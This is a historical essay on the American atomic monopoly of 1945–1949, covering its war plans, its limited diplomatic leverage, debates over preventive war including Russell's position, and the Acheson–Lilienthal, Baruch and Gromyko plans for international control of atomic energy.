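Truman did not like the plan. He told the chiefs of staff to prepare one without atomic weapons, partly because he thought an international agreement might still ban them, and partly because he doubted the public would accept their use. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, stopped work on the alternative that summer, after the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin.

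Forrestal also wanted the military to hold the bombs. On 21 July, a month into the blockade, he argued to Truman that the existing arrangement would cause confusion and delay after a surprise attack. Truman's budget director, James Webb, warned that other governments might read a transfer as secret preparation for war. He also noted that the navy and air force were still quarrelling over which would carry out an atomic attack. Truman refused the request, citing "political considerations".

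In September the National Security Council settled part of the question in a paper, NSC-30. The armed forces were to plan on using atomic weapons, but the president would decide whether to use them in a war. The paper gave no conditions under which he would use them. By then the military had a war plan that depended on the bomb, but it held no bombs and had no assurance that it would get them. The arrangements later improved, and in December the Commission and the military successfully rehearsed an emergency handover with dummy weapons.

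Trojan replaced Halfmoon that winter and called for 133 bombs on 70 cities. NRDC estimates that the United States had 110 bombs at the end of 1948, so it probably did not yet have enough for the plan. It would have had enough in the first half of 1949, only months before the Soviet test. The United States therefore had the arsenal its planners thought they needed for well under one year of its four-year technological lead.

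### The Harmon Report

In October 1948 Forrestal asked the chiefs of staff what the attack would achieve. Six officers, two from each service, studied the question under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the air force. Their report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, May 1949), covered Trojan's opening phase, which the air force expected to take about 30 days.

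They estimated that it would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, though not permanently. Oil refining would suffer most, and aviation fuel would soon run critically short. Of the 28 million people in the target cities, as many as 2.7 million would die and another 4 million would be injured.

The committee concluded that the bombing would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or critically weaken its leaders' hold on the people. It thought the attack would confirm for most Soviet citizens what their government had told them about foreign powers, and make them more willing to fight. The judgement about surrender is plausible, because the war with Germany had killed roughly ten times as many Soviet people as the bombing was expected to kill, and the country had not surrendered. The committee also thought the attack would not "seriously" impair the Soviet army's ability to advance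 quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. Fuel and equipment would run down later, but the committee had little reliable information about the stockpiles that would determine how fast.

Harmon and colleagues still favoured early use. They called the bomb the only means of rapidly doing serious damage to the Soviet capacity for war and urged every reasonable effort to deliver as many as possible. In the report's assessment, the bomb would have been militarily useful, but the United States would still have had to fight a long war. The chiefs of staff broadly accepted the conclusions, although they thought nobody could estimate the psychological effects with any confidence.

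All these figures are based on the assumption that every bomb would reach its target. The chiefs had left the question of delivery to a separate study, and there was good reason to worry about whether the bombers could do it. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of the Strategic Air Command, ordered his crews to make a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, at night and from high altitude, and none of them completed the mission as briefed.

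Secrecy made the planning worse. Harmon's committee quoted an intelligence estimate of how far the Soviet army would advance in a war. The intelligence analysts said they could not account for atomic attacks because nobody had told them when the attacks would come or on what scale.

### London, September 1945

The arsenal's weakness would have mattered little to diplomacy if Soviet leaders had feared the bomb enough to make concessions. American officials at first had some hope that they would. The historian Gar Alperovitz later argued that Truman bombed Japan partly to impress Moscow. *American Foreign Relations* considers that argument overstated, because Truman was thinking mainly about ending the war, but accepts that he expected the monopoly to bring a great advantage.

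Secretary of State James Byrnes was the first to try to use the advantage, when the foreign ministers of the wartime allies met in London in September 1945 to discuss the peace treaties. He wanted more representative governments in Romania and Bulgaria, which the Red Army occupied. A week earlier, Stimson had written in his diary that Byrnes was counting on the bomb to help him through the conference.

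Byrnes never made a formal threat. The closest he came was joking to the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, at a reception that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket unless Molotov stopped stalling. Molotov answered with jokes of his own, which the historian Gregg Herken calls "reverse atomic psychology" because they let the Americans know that the bomb would not win them political concessions.

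Byrnes won no concessions in London. The conference broke up in October over whether France and China could take part in drafting the treaties, and by December he had turned to negotiation. He had little reason to expect more, because nobody believed that the United States would bomb its recent ally over the composition of the Romanian cabinet, so Molotov could simply wait.

### Iran, 1946

Iran is the case most often cited as a success for the bomb. Soviet troops had occupied northern Iran since 1941, and a treaty required them to leave by 2 March 1946. They stayed, and Moscow backed a separatist government in the province of Azerbaijan while pressing Iran for an oil concession.

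The United States wanted Soviet troops out of Iran. It sent Moscow a note of protest and supported Iran's complaint at the United Nations Security Council. On 24 March the Soviet government announced that its forces would leave within about six weeks. They were gone by early May, which was all Washington had asked for.

Truman later claimed to have done more than protest, telling a press conference in April 1952 that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum to get out. The White House explained the same day that he had not used "ultimatum" in its technical sense. Senator Henry Jackson later recalled a stronger version, in which Truman told him he had given the Soviets 48 hours to leave or the United States would drop the bomb on them.

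There is no good evidence for either version. State Department historians found no ultimatum in their department's files or those of the Defense Department. Several of the most senior officials of 1946, who would probably have remembered such a message, could not confirm that Truman had sent one. Truman seems to have embellished the story in retelling it.

The prospect of oil also gave the Soviets a reason to leave. Iran's prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, had offered them a joint oil company, subject to parliament's approval, and he signed the agreement in early April. Parliament rejected it the following year, after the Soviet troops had left. Stalin may have had the bomb in mind when he withdrew the troops, but the public protest and the promise of oil are enough to explain the decision. The case is consistent with the theory of atomic leverage but gives it little support.

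### Berlin, 1948–1949

In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin. It wanted to stop the Western powers from setting up a separate West German state or, failing that, to force them out of the city. The Western powers wanted to stay in Berlin and go ahead with the new state.

In July the United States sent about 60 B-29s to Britain. They had not been modified to carry atomic bombs, though many people at the time took them for atomic bombers and American Foreign Relations says that they "may have been modified" for that purpose. They also had no atomic bombs to carry, since Truman was refusing that month to let the military hold the weapons. The first B-29s in Britain that could carry atomic bombs arrived in mid-1949, after the blockade had ended.

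Officials had several motives for sending the aircraft, and frightening Stalin was not necessarily the main one. Forrestal listed three in his diary: to show Americans how seriously their government took the crisis, to give the air force practice, and to establish the bombers in Britain before the British could change their minds.

Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, some ten months after the bombers arrived. By then the Western powers had shown that they could supply the city by air through a winter, and their own trade restrictions were hurting the Soviet zone of Germany. The airlift and the trade restrictions seem to have been the main reasons he lifted it. If the bombers had intimidated him, he would probably have given way sooner. The Western powers kept their position in Berlin, and the West German state was founded that same month.

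The bomb may still have affected how Stalin ran the blockade. Soviet forces harassed the transport aircraft but did not try to shoot them down, although unarmed planes on fixed routes were easy targets. Stalin plainly wanted to avoid a war, but it is uncertain how much of his caution came from the bomb and how much from the prospect of fighting the United States at all, only three years after the Second World War.

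### Whether the monopoly gave leverage

One can easily argue from the events of these years that the bomb brought almost nothing. During the monopoly, communists took power in Czechoslovakia, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on the rest of eastern Europe and blockaded Berlin, and communist armies won most of China. Lilienthal told Truman in November 1949 that the country had suffered from an "over-valuation" of the bomb, which many people took for a cheap and easy answer to the country's security problems. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, goes further, arguing that the United States could not sustain or take advantage of nuclear superiority at any time in the Cold War.

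In most of these examples, the United States tried to make the Soviet Union give something up, or hoped that it would. That is usually harder than deterring a government from starting something new. A threat to bomb Moscow over Bulgaria was not believable, but a threat to bomb it in response to an invasion of France might have been. The failure to win concessions is therefore weak evidence about whether the bomb could deter an attack.

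The bomb could have deterred an invasion even if, as the Harmon committee thought, it could not have stopped one. A government may hold back from a war that it expects to begin well if the war would leave 70 of its cities in ruins. Stalin also did not need an exact count of American bombs to be worried by them.

It is hard to credit the bomb with deterring a Soviet invasion, because nobody has shown that Stalin wanted to invade. In February 1945, before any bomb existed, the American chiefs of staff expected the Soviet Union to avoid a major war until its economy had recovered, which they did not expect before 1952. That forecast did not rely on the bomb, and the events of the next four years bear it out. Deterrence may have added a margin of safety, but its size cannot be inferred from what Stalin refrained from doing.

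The claim that the monopoly made American commitments affordable is better supported, because it depends on what American officials believed, which they recorded. In December 1947 Forrestal argued that so long as the country could outproduce the world, control the sea and strike inland with the atomic bomb, it could "assume certain risks otherwise unacceptable". He meant that it could put up with weak armed forces while it spent its money on restoring trade and the balance of power. Military spending averaged about $15 billion a year from 1946 until the Korean War. In April 1949 the United States joined NATO and promised to help defend Western Europe, which its planners did not think they could hold.

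Some of this would have happened without the monopoly. Congress was demanding deep cuts, and the army shrank from more than eight million men to fewer than two million in nine months, regardless of what the planners thought of the bomb. The monopoly seems to have let officials take on new obligations without first reversing the cuts. In January 1950 the chiefs of staff told Truman that they needed more atomic weapons, partly to bridge the resulting "wide gap" between the country's military commitments and its capabilities.

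NATO is therefore the best candidate for a lasting American gain from the nuclear lead. When the treaty was signed, less than five months before the Soviet test, the United States had yet to pay for the forces to back it. The agreement was also with allies who wanted protection and had reason to accept American terms, and the United States gained nothing comparable from the Soviet Union.

David Holloway, who has studied the Soviet side closely, concludes that the bomb probably made Stalin more careful about using force, because he feared starting a war. It also made him less willing to compromise, because he feared that any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure.

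## Proposals to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb

Since the monopoly won so few concessions, some people wanted to use the bomb, or at least threaten to, while only the United States had it. Such a preventive war differs from pre-emption, which means striking an enemy who is about to attack. Some advocates wanted to attack whatever Moscow did, while others wanted an ultimatum, usually a demand that the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy or face war.

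### Who wanted a war or an ultimatum

Several of the military advocates had studied the effects of bombing for the government. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes a classified memorandum in which Admiral Ralph Ofstie, a director of the official survey of wartime bombing, strongly favoured a preventive war with atomic weapons. General Orvil Anderson, the main author of the survey's report on the air campaign against Japan, argued that an enemy commits "an overt act of war" by building a force intended for America's eventual destruction. By that definition, a Soviet bomb factory would count as an act of war, and bombing it would be self-defence. Anderson made similar arguments in lectures at the Air War College from 1947, and lost his post there in 1950 after he recommended preventive war in an interview.

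A milder proposal reached Truman. The board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini, led by the physicist Karl Compton, reported in December 1947 that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defence against atomic attack. It wanted Congress to redefine aggression and make it the president's duty to order an atomic strike to head off an attack on the United States. The chiefs of staff agreed that Truman should consider the change, and bracketed the relevant paragraphs for him. Gentile treats this as a proposal for preventive war, but it seems at least partly closer to pre-emption, because the board was worried about a future enemy that already had atomic weapons.

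Among civilians, the military columnist George Fielding Eliot wanted the United States to bomb the Soviet Union unless it accepted the Baruch Plan. John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found game theory, favored attacking without an ultimatum. He reportedly said, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

The most prominent official to argue publicly for war did so a year after the first Soviet test. On 25 August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews told a Boston audience that Americans should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace" and become "aggressors for peace", according to *What Are We Waiting For?*, a study of the public controversy that followed.

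### What Bertrand Russell advocated

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell is the best-known person linked to preventive war, partly because he later campaigned against nuclear weapons. He wanted a world government with armed forces strong enough to stop any country from going to war, and he thought the Soviet Union was the main obstacle. In October 1945 he wrote that war would be justified if the Soviet Union refused to join after being given time to reflect, and that "a casus belli would not be difficult to find". In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society that a strong alliance should invite the Soviet Union to join and go to war if it refused. He was inclined to think the Soviets would give way.

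Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes calling for war unconditionally from threatening it, and threats the speaker expects to work from threats he expects to fail. He finds that Russell never called for war unconditionally, and that in his public statements from 1945 to 1947 Russell expected the threat to work. Russell became more pessimistic in 1948. That May he wrote privately to Walter Marseille, an American psychiatrist, that he did not think the Soviets would yield without war. He expected western Europe to be "lost to civilization for centuries" in such a war, but still thought the war worthwhile.

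David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, denies that Russell publicly advocated preventive war. He compares Russell to a police officer who warns a suspect about the death penalty to get a confession, not to argue for an execution. Blitz thinks this distinction between threatening and advocating holds despite the chance that Moscow would refuse. Douglas Lackey, another scholar of Russell, thinks it nearly disappears when the threat is meant to make a country give up its sovereignty. Perkins replies that Russell asked the Soviet Union to give up only its claimed right to arm and make war, and would have let it keep its form of government.

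Critics often cite a talk that Russell gave at Westminster School in November 1948. Nigel Lawson, a pupil there who later became Britain's Chancellor of the Exchequer, remembered him calling for a nuclear strike. In the printed version, which is milder, someone asked about Britain's chances in another war, and Russell answered that, if Soviet aggression continued, a war before the Soviets had the bomb would be better than one afterwards. In the talk itself, he recommended strengthening the Western alliance.

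Perkins's account fits the evidence better than Blitz's. Russell recommended a threat that he was prepared to carry out, though he did not call for a surprise attack. If his forecast in the Marseille letter was right, a government that followed his advice would have ended up at war. Blitz attributes the letter's tone to the Berlin blockade, but the full blockade began only the following month. Russell later gave conflicting accounts of his position. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". In 1959 he told the BBC that it was "entirely true" that he had advocated preventive war, then explained that he had meant pressure backed by a willingness to fight.

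### The commitment problem

The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell later worked out the general logic behind such proposals. Two governments normally have a reason to settle a dispute, because a war destroys things they could have divided between them. A settlement can still fail if one of them is about to become much stronger. That government can promise to keep to today's terms, but once it is stronger it can demand better ones, and no court can hold it to its word. This commitment problem can lead to war even when both governments understand the situation perfectly.

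Suppose the United States and the Soviet Union are in dispute over something worth 100 to each, such as the political future of Europe. If the United States fights now, it wins everything with probability 0.8 and suffers losses of *c*, measured in the same units, so it can expect 80 − *c*. If it waits until the Soviet Union has the bomb, it can expect about half, or 50. Attacking is better than waiting only if *c* is below 30.

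Let *c* be 20, so that war is worth 60 to the United States. The Soviet Union can expect only 20 from the war, minus its own costs. It would be willing to promise the Americans 65 and keep 35, which would leave both better off than war. But once it has the bomb, it can insist on an even split. Washington knows this, so it attacks because it values the promise at only 50, less than the 60 it expects from war.

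An agreement could avoid preventive war if it stopped the shift in power itself. If inspectors could reliably keep the Soviet Union from building a bomb, Washington would not have to trust Moscow's promises about how it would behave with one. The proposed ultimatum over the Baruch Plan was meant to force such an agreement. Proposals to threaten rival AI projects rest on the same reasoning.

An ultimatum also looks better on paper than an attack. Suppose there is an even chance that Moscow gives in, which would be worth 80 to the United States, and that a refusal means war. The expected result is 80 − *c*/2, which is better than waiting whenever *c* is below 60. So it matters a lot whether Russell expected the threat to work. But if *c* is between 30 and 60, the United States would do better to back down after a refusal than to fight, and a Soviet government that understood this would refuse.

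George Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed the policy of containing Soviet expansion, warned that a tactless threat could leave Soviet leaders unable to back down without losing face, even when backing down was sensible.

### What the conditions of 1948 did to the numbers

A probability of 0.8 is far too high if winning means forcing the Soviet Union to surrender by bombing it. The United States had about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and the Harmon committee concluded the next year that even 133 would not be enough. If the probability falls to 0.6, an attack is worthwhile only when *c* is below 10, and at 0.5 or less it is never worthwhile.

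The figure is more plausible for a long war, in which American industry would eventually give the United States the advantage. But a long war would have meant years of fighting and probably a Soviet occupation of much of western Europe, which was a large part of what the two sides were competing for. The case for an attack required both a high chance of victory and low losses, a combination that was not available in 1948.

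The value of waiting was also uncertain. Kennan thought the Soviet leaders were in no hurry because they believed history was on their side. If patient containment would have left the United States with 70 instead of 50, an attack was worthwhile only if the losses from it were below 10. *Book Excerpt* (2006), published by the Virginia public broadcaster VPM, argues that events have settled the question, since the Soviet Union was always weaker than it seemed and eventually collapsed. The collapse suggests that waiting was worth more than an even split, but it does not show that waiting was safe, because the two countries could have fought a nuclear war in the meantime and came close in 1962.

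Russell expected exactly such a war. Suppose that in a later war, with both sides armed, the United States has an even chance of winning and suffers losses of 60, so that the war is worth −10. If that war is certain, attacking now is better than waiting as long as the losses from attacking are below 90. If its probability is one in ten, waiting is worth 44 and the limit falls to 36. The argument for attacking depends heavily on the belief that war is inevitable. American military studies of the time gave that belief little support, since they predicted that the Soviet Union would avoid a major war for several years.

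Even people convinced by the argument for attacking had a reason to wait. The CIA's July 1948 forecast suggested that the Soviet Union was about five years from having a bomb, and the American stockpile was growing fast, so waiting seemed to make an attack more effective at little risk. Washington learned that it had less time only when it discovered the Soviet test, which was too late to attack before the Soviet Union had a bomb.

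### Why the United States did not attack

Two of the reasons were military: the American arsenal was small, and western Europe was exposed to Soviet attack. As late as April 1950, the National Security Council's *NSC 68* predicted that if war came that year or soon after, the United States and its allies could at first do little more than launch an atomic attack and fight delaying actions.

War-weariness probably contributed to American restraint in 1945 and 1946, when Americans wanted their soldiers home, but it is a poor explanation for restraint in 1950. *What Are We Waiting For?* finds that many Americans supported preventive war in 1950 and 1951, and that many Americans did not know how few bombs the country had or how hard they were to deliver. Secrecy about the stockpile may therefore have increased support for preventive war.

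The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon, considers the American moral aversion to starting wars probably the most important reason the United States did not attack. This aversion did not extend to bombing cities, since the same government had destroyed two in Japan and was planning to bomb 70 in the Soviet Union if war came.

NSC 68 listed war as one of four possible courses and rejected it partly on moral grounds. It called responsibility for a surprise attack "morally corrosive" and predicted that many people, especially in western Europe, would doubt that the war was just. Victory would then leave the United States trying to build a stable order among nations that distrusted it, and little closer to winning the ideological conflict. These moral objections also have practical consequences that belong in *c*. NSC 68 rejected ultimatums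 too, saying that the country was "not prepared to threaten" the use of its atomic superiority to force an agreement.

Truman publicly rejected preventive war in a broadcast on 1 September 1950, a week after Matthews's speech, calling it "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries" (Truman Library, 1950). He wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing "except peace".

### How seriously officials considered it

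Scholars disagree about how close these proposals came to becoming policy. The Office of Net Assessment's study, whose chapter titles match those of Quester's *Preemption, prevention and proliferation* (2009), concludes that the idea "never got a serious hearing". Gentile agrees that it never became official policy but argues that it was widespread and influenced postwar planning. According to Gilbert's *Preempt or Prevent*, the writer Richard Rhodes goes further and says that senior strategists "seriously considered" an attack in the late 1940s.

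The war plans are weaker evidence than they look. Perkins cites a claim that two of them, Broiler and Trojan, were designs for an unprovoked surprise attack. But the planners generally assumed that a Soviet offensive would begin the war. The plans show that the military meant to use atomic bombs early in a war, not that it meant to start one. The Compton board's report is better evidence, because the chiefs of staff sent it to the president and did not argue against it.

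Some of the disagreement may come from the dates each study covers. *War for Peace* (Buhite and Hamel, 1990) covers the question up to 1955, and Marc Trachtenberg's study of the American nuclear advantage as a "wasting asset" covers 1949 to 1954. The idea of attacking may well have had more support in those later years than during the monopoly, since the United States had many more bombs and could see its advantage shrinking. In 1953, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb, a committee under the retired air force general James Doolittle recommended an ultimatum.

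## The American and Soviet plans for international control, 1946

The Baruch Plan, which Eliot wanted to impose by ultimatum, began as an American offer in June 1946. By then American and British leaders had been hearing proposals for international control for two years.

### Early proposals, 1944–1945

The first proposal for international control came from Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who had escaped to Britain during the war and advised the scientists at Los Alamos. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on control before the bomb was finished. In a July memorandum for Roosevelt, he warned that without a timely agreement, the lasting danger might outweigh any temporary advantage. Zaidi and Dafoe note that he called for a full exchange of information and some "guarantee of common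 security", but did not cover the stages of an agreement, verification or what would happen to existing plants. Churchill and Roosevelt rejected his proposal in September and agreed to keep the project secret.

Bush and Conant were a little more specific when they wrote to Stimson that same month. They wanted to share scientific findings with every country, keep manufacturing and military details secret, and have an international organisation carry out inspections.

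On 11 September 1945, ten days before he retired, Stimson sent Truman a memorandum proposing that the United States, with British backing, approach Moscow directly instead of starting with a large international body. The United States would offer to stop making and improving atomic bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same, and to lock away the bombs it had. He argued that Soviet distrust would grow if the United States went on negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip". The Cabinet was divided. None of the later American plans offered to halt production at the outset.

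In November 1945, Vannevar Bush gave Secretary of State James Byrnes a plan in three stages. First, a United Nations agency would spread scientific information and give scientists access to basic research in every country. Next, inspections would begin, and countries would gradually exchange information about raw materials and plants, leaving the most secret practical know-how until last. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only in the third stage. This order protected the United States, because it could see whether inspection worked before it gave up any weapons.

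Byrnes had just come back from London without winning any concessions, and he adopted a modified version. Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky of the State Department drafted it so that one stage could begin before the previous one was complete. Byrnes took their draft to Moscow in December, and on 27 December he, Molotov and the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, jointly proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

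The UN General Assembly created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946. It asked the commission for proposals on exchanging scientific information, confining atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminating atomic weapons, and protecting states that complied "by way of inspection and other means". The work was to proceed in stages, each building confidence for the next. By supporting the resolution, the Soviet Union accepted inspection and stages in principle before either side presented a plan, but the Assembly had not settled whether inspection or disarmament would come first.

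### Why the American consultants rejected inspection alone

Washington now needed a position to take to the commission. In January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, whose members included Bush, Conant and Groves. The committee gave the work to five consultants. Their chairman was Lilienthal, who then ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power corporation. The others were Oppenheimer and executives from a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric. They worked almost full-time for seven weeks and set out a unanimous plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

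The consultants first considered the scheme most people had in mind, in which countries would promise not to build bombs and international inspectors would check that they complied. They concluded that it would fail as long as countries ran their own atomic industries.

Inspection would be difficult partly because peaceful and military nuclear work share many steps. A reactor that generates power can also produce plutonium, so an inspector who finds one has to work out what its owner intends. Inspection would also take many people. A single plant for enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion, one of the methods used at Oak Ridge, would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists and possibly even students were working.

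Barnard and colleagues doubted that able people would want to be inspectors. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind, and could hardly look for a factory that used a process they didn't know existed. The political problems seemed worse. Foreigners with special privileges would question citizens and pry into industrial secrets, which the consultants thought Americans would resent as much as anyone. Every inspection would imply that the host country might be cheating, and a country that suspected its neighbours would have a strong motive to cheat first.

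### The Atomic Development Authority

The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. Only an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, would be allowed to do dangerous atomic work. An inspector would no longer have to judge whether a country meant to misuse its uranium mine, because any mine that did not belong to the Authority would be illegal. The scheme depended on the fact that nobody could make an atomic explosive without uranium. Thorium, a more abundant element, could also yield one, but only with the help of uranium.

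The consultants classed an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing fissile material, or turning that material into a weapon. The Authority would therefore:

- own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and mine and refine the ore;
- own and run the plants that enriched uranium or made plutonium, including Oak Ridge and Hanford;
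- own the stockpiles of fissile material;
- carry out all research on atomic explosives, so that it always knew more than anyone trying to evade it.

Countries and private firms could use radioactive tracers in medicine and science, run small research reactors, and eventually operate power reactors on fuel leased from the Authority. Inspection would continue in a reduced form. Geologists would need access to every region where ore might exist, and engineers would visit the licensed reactors. If the Authority was suspicious of a site it had no right to enter, it might have to make its case to an outside body such as the International Court.

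### What would happen if the scheme broke down

The consultants did not expect the Authority to be able to defend its plants against a host country, because a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. They proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance". A government that seized the plants on its territory would reveal its intentions, and other governments could respond by seizing the plants on theirs.

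How well this would work depended on the time between the seizure and the first bomb. Barnard and colleagues estimated that a country that diverted the fuel from one licensed power reactor would need two or three years to make a few weapons. Baruch later gave a figure of 12 months for a country that seized one of the Authority's own production plants, or perhaps much less if it had prepared in secret. An arms race could still have followed a breakdown, but the balance would have meant that it began in the open, with the main powers in roughly the same position apart from any secret preparations.

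For years before the scheme was fully in place, the only large plants would be in the United States, and the consultants pointed out that their country would be in a "favorable position" if the effort collapsed during this transition. They meant to reassure Americans, but the State Department published the report, so Soviet officials could read the same sentence.

Acheson's committee offered similar reassurance about secrets. The United States would have to reveal some theoretical information just to explain its proposals. The committee thought the information might save up to a year for a country otherwise able to build a bomb in five. The United States could withhold details of the bomb's construction until the last stage.

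Barnard and colleagues left most of the timetable to negotiation. They insisted only that the Authority start with raw materials, since nothing else would work until it controlled them. The United States would have to stop making bombs at some point, but the plan did not require it to stop when talks began or even when the Authority was created. They thought the order of the other steps would decide whether countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked. They could therefore agree on the plan's design and leave the hardest political question to the diplomats.

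### The mistake about denatured material

The plan let countries run power reactors partly because the consultants believed the Authority could "denature" the fuel. Denaturing meant mixing fissile material with another isotope of the same element. The mixture would still work in a reactor but would be unsuitable for a bomb. A country could not separate the two isotopes by ordinary chemistry because they are chemically identical.

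Newspaper readers took this to mean that science had found a way to make atomic fuel harmless. Groves called together twelve Manhattan Project scientists to correct the impression, and their statement of 9 April appears in the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Two of them, Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, had helped write the original report. They said that denaturing could not provide adequate safety on its own, and that in some cases it would make a weapon less effective but not impossible. It would probably take one to three years to build a plant to reverse the process and treat enough material for a significant number of bombs. A country that already had such a plant might need only months.

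Zaidi and Dafoe state that denaturing is not technically possible. They are right about plutonium, because weapon designers can make some kind of bomb from almost any mixture of isotopes that a power reactor produces. But uranium-235 can be diluted with enough uranium-238 that nobody can make a practical bomb from it without enriching it again.

The error about plutonium affected the plan for licensed reactors, which the consultants expected to supply about half of all atomic power. Without a safe form of plutonium, the Authority would have had to run many of those reactors itself or inspect them closely for theft of fuel, and the consultants had already concluded that such inspection would not work.

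### What Baruch changed

Baruch, a 75-year-old financier chosen by Truman, presented the American proposal at the commission's first meeting on 14 June. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the printed text of his speech, kept the Authority and most of its functions. Its main addition was punishment, which the consultants had barely discussed. They had relied on an early warning and assumed that other countries would respond to it, "alone or in concert".

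Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for five offences, among them possessing a bomb, separating material for one, and seizing a plant that belonged to the Authority. He did not specify the penalties, but he suggested that the United Nations could hold individuals responsible, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg. Zaidi and Dafoe interpret the penalties as including a possible atomic attack.

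Under the United Nations Charter, the Security Council could punish a country only if all five great powers agreed, so any of the five could block its own punishment. Baruch therefore proposed that no country be able to veto punishment for atomic violations, and said he was asking for no other change to the veto.

The United States may not have gained much from removing the veto. If a great power seized the plants on its territory, only war was likely to stop it, and other great powers could go to war without a vote of the Security Council. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore judge the veto "probably strategically worthless", although Baruch made it the focus of his opposition to the Soviet plan.

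Baruch was also more accommodating to private business. Barnard and colleagues had wanted the Authority to do all the mining of uranium and thorium itself. Baruch asked only that it bring supplies "under its dominion", with arrangements that could differ between deposits and as little interference as possible with existing private and corporate interests. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as shifting responsibility for mining and refining to private industry, but the speech is vaguer, allowing private mining under the Authority's control without promising it.

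They also count an early survey of Soviet resources among Baruch's changes. They call it a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned where the Soviet Union's uranium was and then abandoned the process after giving up very little. Baruch's speech did call for a worldwide survey of uranium and thorium as one of the Authority's "earliest purposes", which would have given the United States a real advantage. But the consultants had already created that advantage by putting raw materials first while leaving the American bombs and plants in place.

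Baruch demanded more than the consultants had before American disarmament could begin. The United States would stop making bombs, and dispose of its existing ones under the terms of the treaty, once an adequate control system was working effectively and the punishments were in place. He did not give a date or say who would decide whether the system was adequate, so the United States could claim that decision.

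### The Gromyko Plan

Gromyko replied on 19 June with two documents. The main one was a three-page draft treaty, which the UN library lists as the United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). Countries that signed it would agree never to make or use atomic weapons and to destroy any they had within three months of the treaty coming into force. The second, the United Nations' *Proposal concerning the organization of the work of the Commission* (1946), proposed two committees, one to organise the exchange of scientific information and the other to see that countries kept the agreement.

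Under the Soviet plan, breaking the treaty would be a crime against humanity, but each country would set the penalties in its own law. The Security Council would oversee the committees, and its permanent members would keep their veto. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, Gromyko also told the commission that the secret of producing atomic energy could not last indefinitely. Truman and his British and Canadian counterparts had said much the same in November 1945.

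Gromyko's treaty would have required the Americans to destroy their few bombs before anyone had a tested way to check whether the Soviet bomb programme had stopped. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to surveyors and accepted limits on its atomic industry while the United States kept its bombs for an unspecified period. The United States would never have accepted Gromyko's plan, and Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians doubt Moscow expected it to succeed.

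The three plans compare as follows. The entries for the Gromyko Plan rely mainly on Zaidi and Dafoe's summary.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report (March 1946) | Baruch Plan (14 June 1946) | Gromyko Plan (19 June 1946) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The Authority owns or leases uranium and thorium deposits, and owns the dangerous plants and stockpiles | The Authority owns or manages dangerous activities; control over ores varies by deposit | No international ownership |
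| Inspection | Ore surveys and visits to licensed reactors; an outside body may grant access to other suspected sites | Similar, with assured access for the Authority's staff | No detailed system; a committee sees that countries comply |
| Order of stages | Raw materials first, then production plants, then explosives; most timing left to negotiation | Early survey of raw materials; control and penalties before disarmament | Ban and destruction of bombs first |
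| Punishment | No set penalties; other countries respond to the warning | Swift and certain penalties for five listed offences | Penalties under each country's own law |
| Veto | No proposal to change it | None over punishment of atomic violations | Kept |
| End of American bombs | At a stage to be negotiated | No date; after control is working and penalties are in place | Within three months of the treaty coming into force |

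### From June to the vote of 30 December

Most of the other governments on the commission sided with the United States. Several had announced their approval by 22 June, when Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, described the session in a telegram.

The work moved to committees, which met in private. On 24 July, Gromyko announced that his government would not accept the American plan, according to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021). The next day the United States carried out its second atomic test at Bikini.

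Two days after his refusal, Gromyko defended his own treaty as the more practical proposal. According to the press report *Soviet's Proposal*, he said that other countries' plans might look radical but could not achieve the world's goal. At the end of July, in a speech reported in the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he answered one of the main objections to the treaty, that only national courts would deal with violations. He said the Security Council could also act and impose sanctions if necessary. This did little to reassure the Americans, since the Soviet Union could still veto sanctions against itself. In the same speech, he said that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

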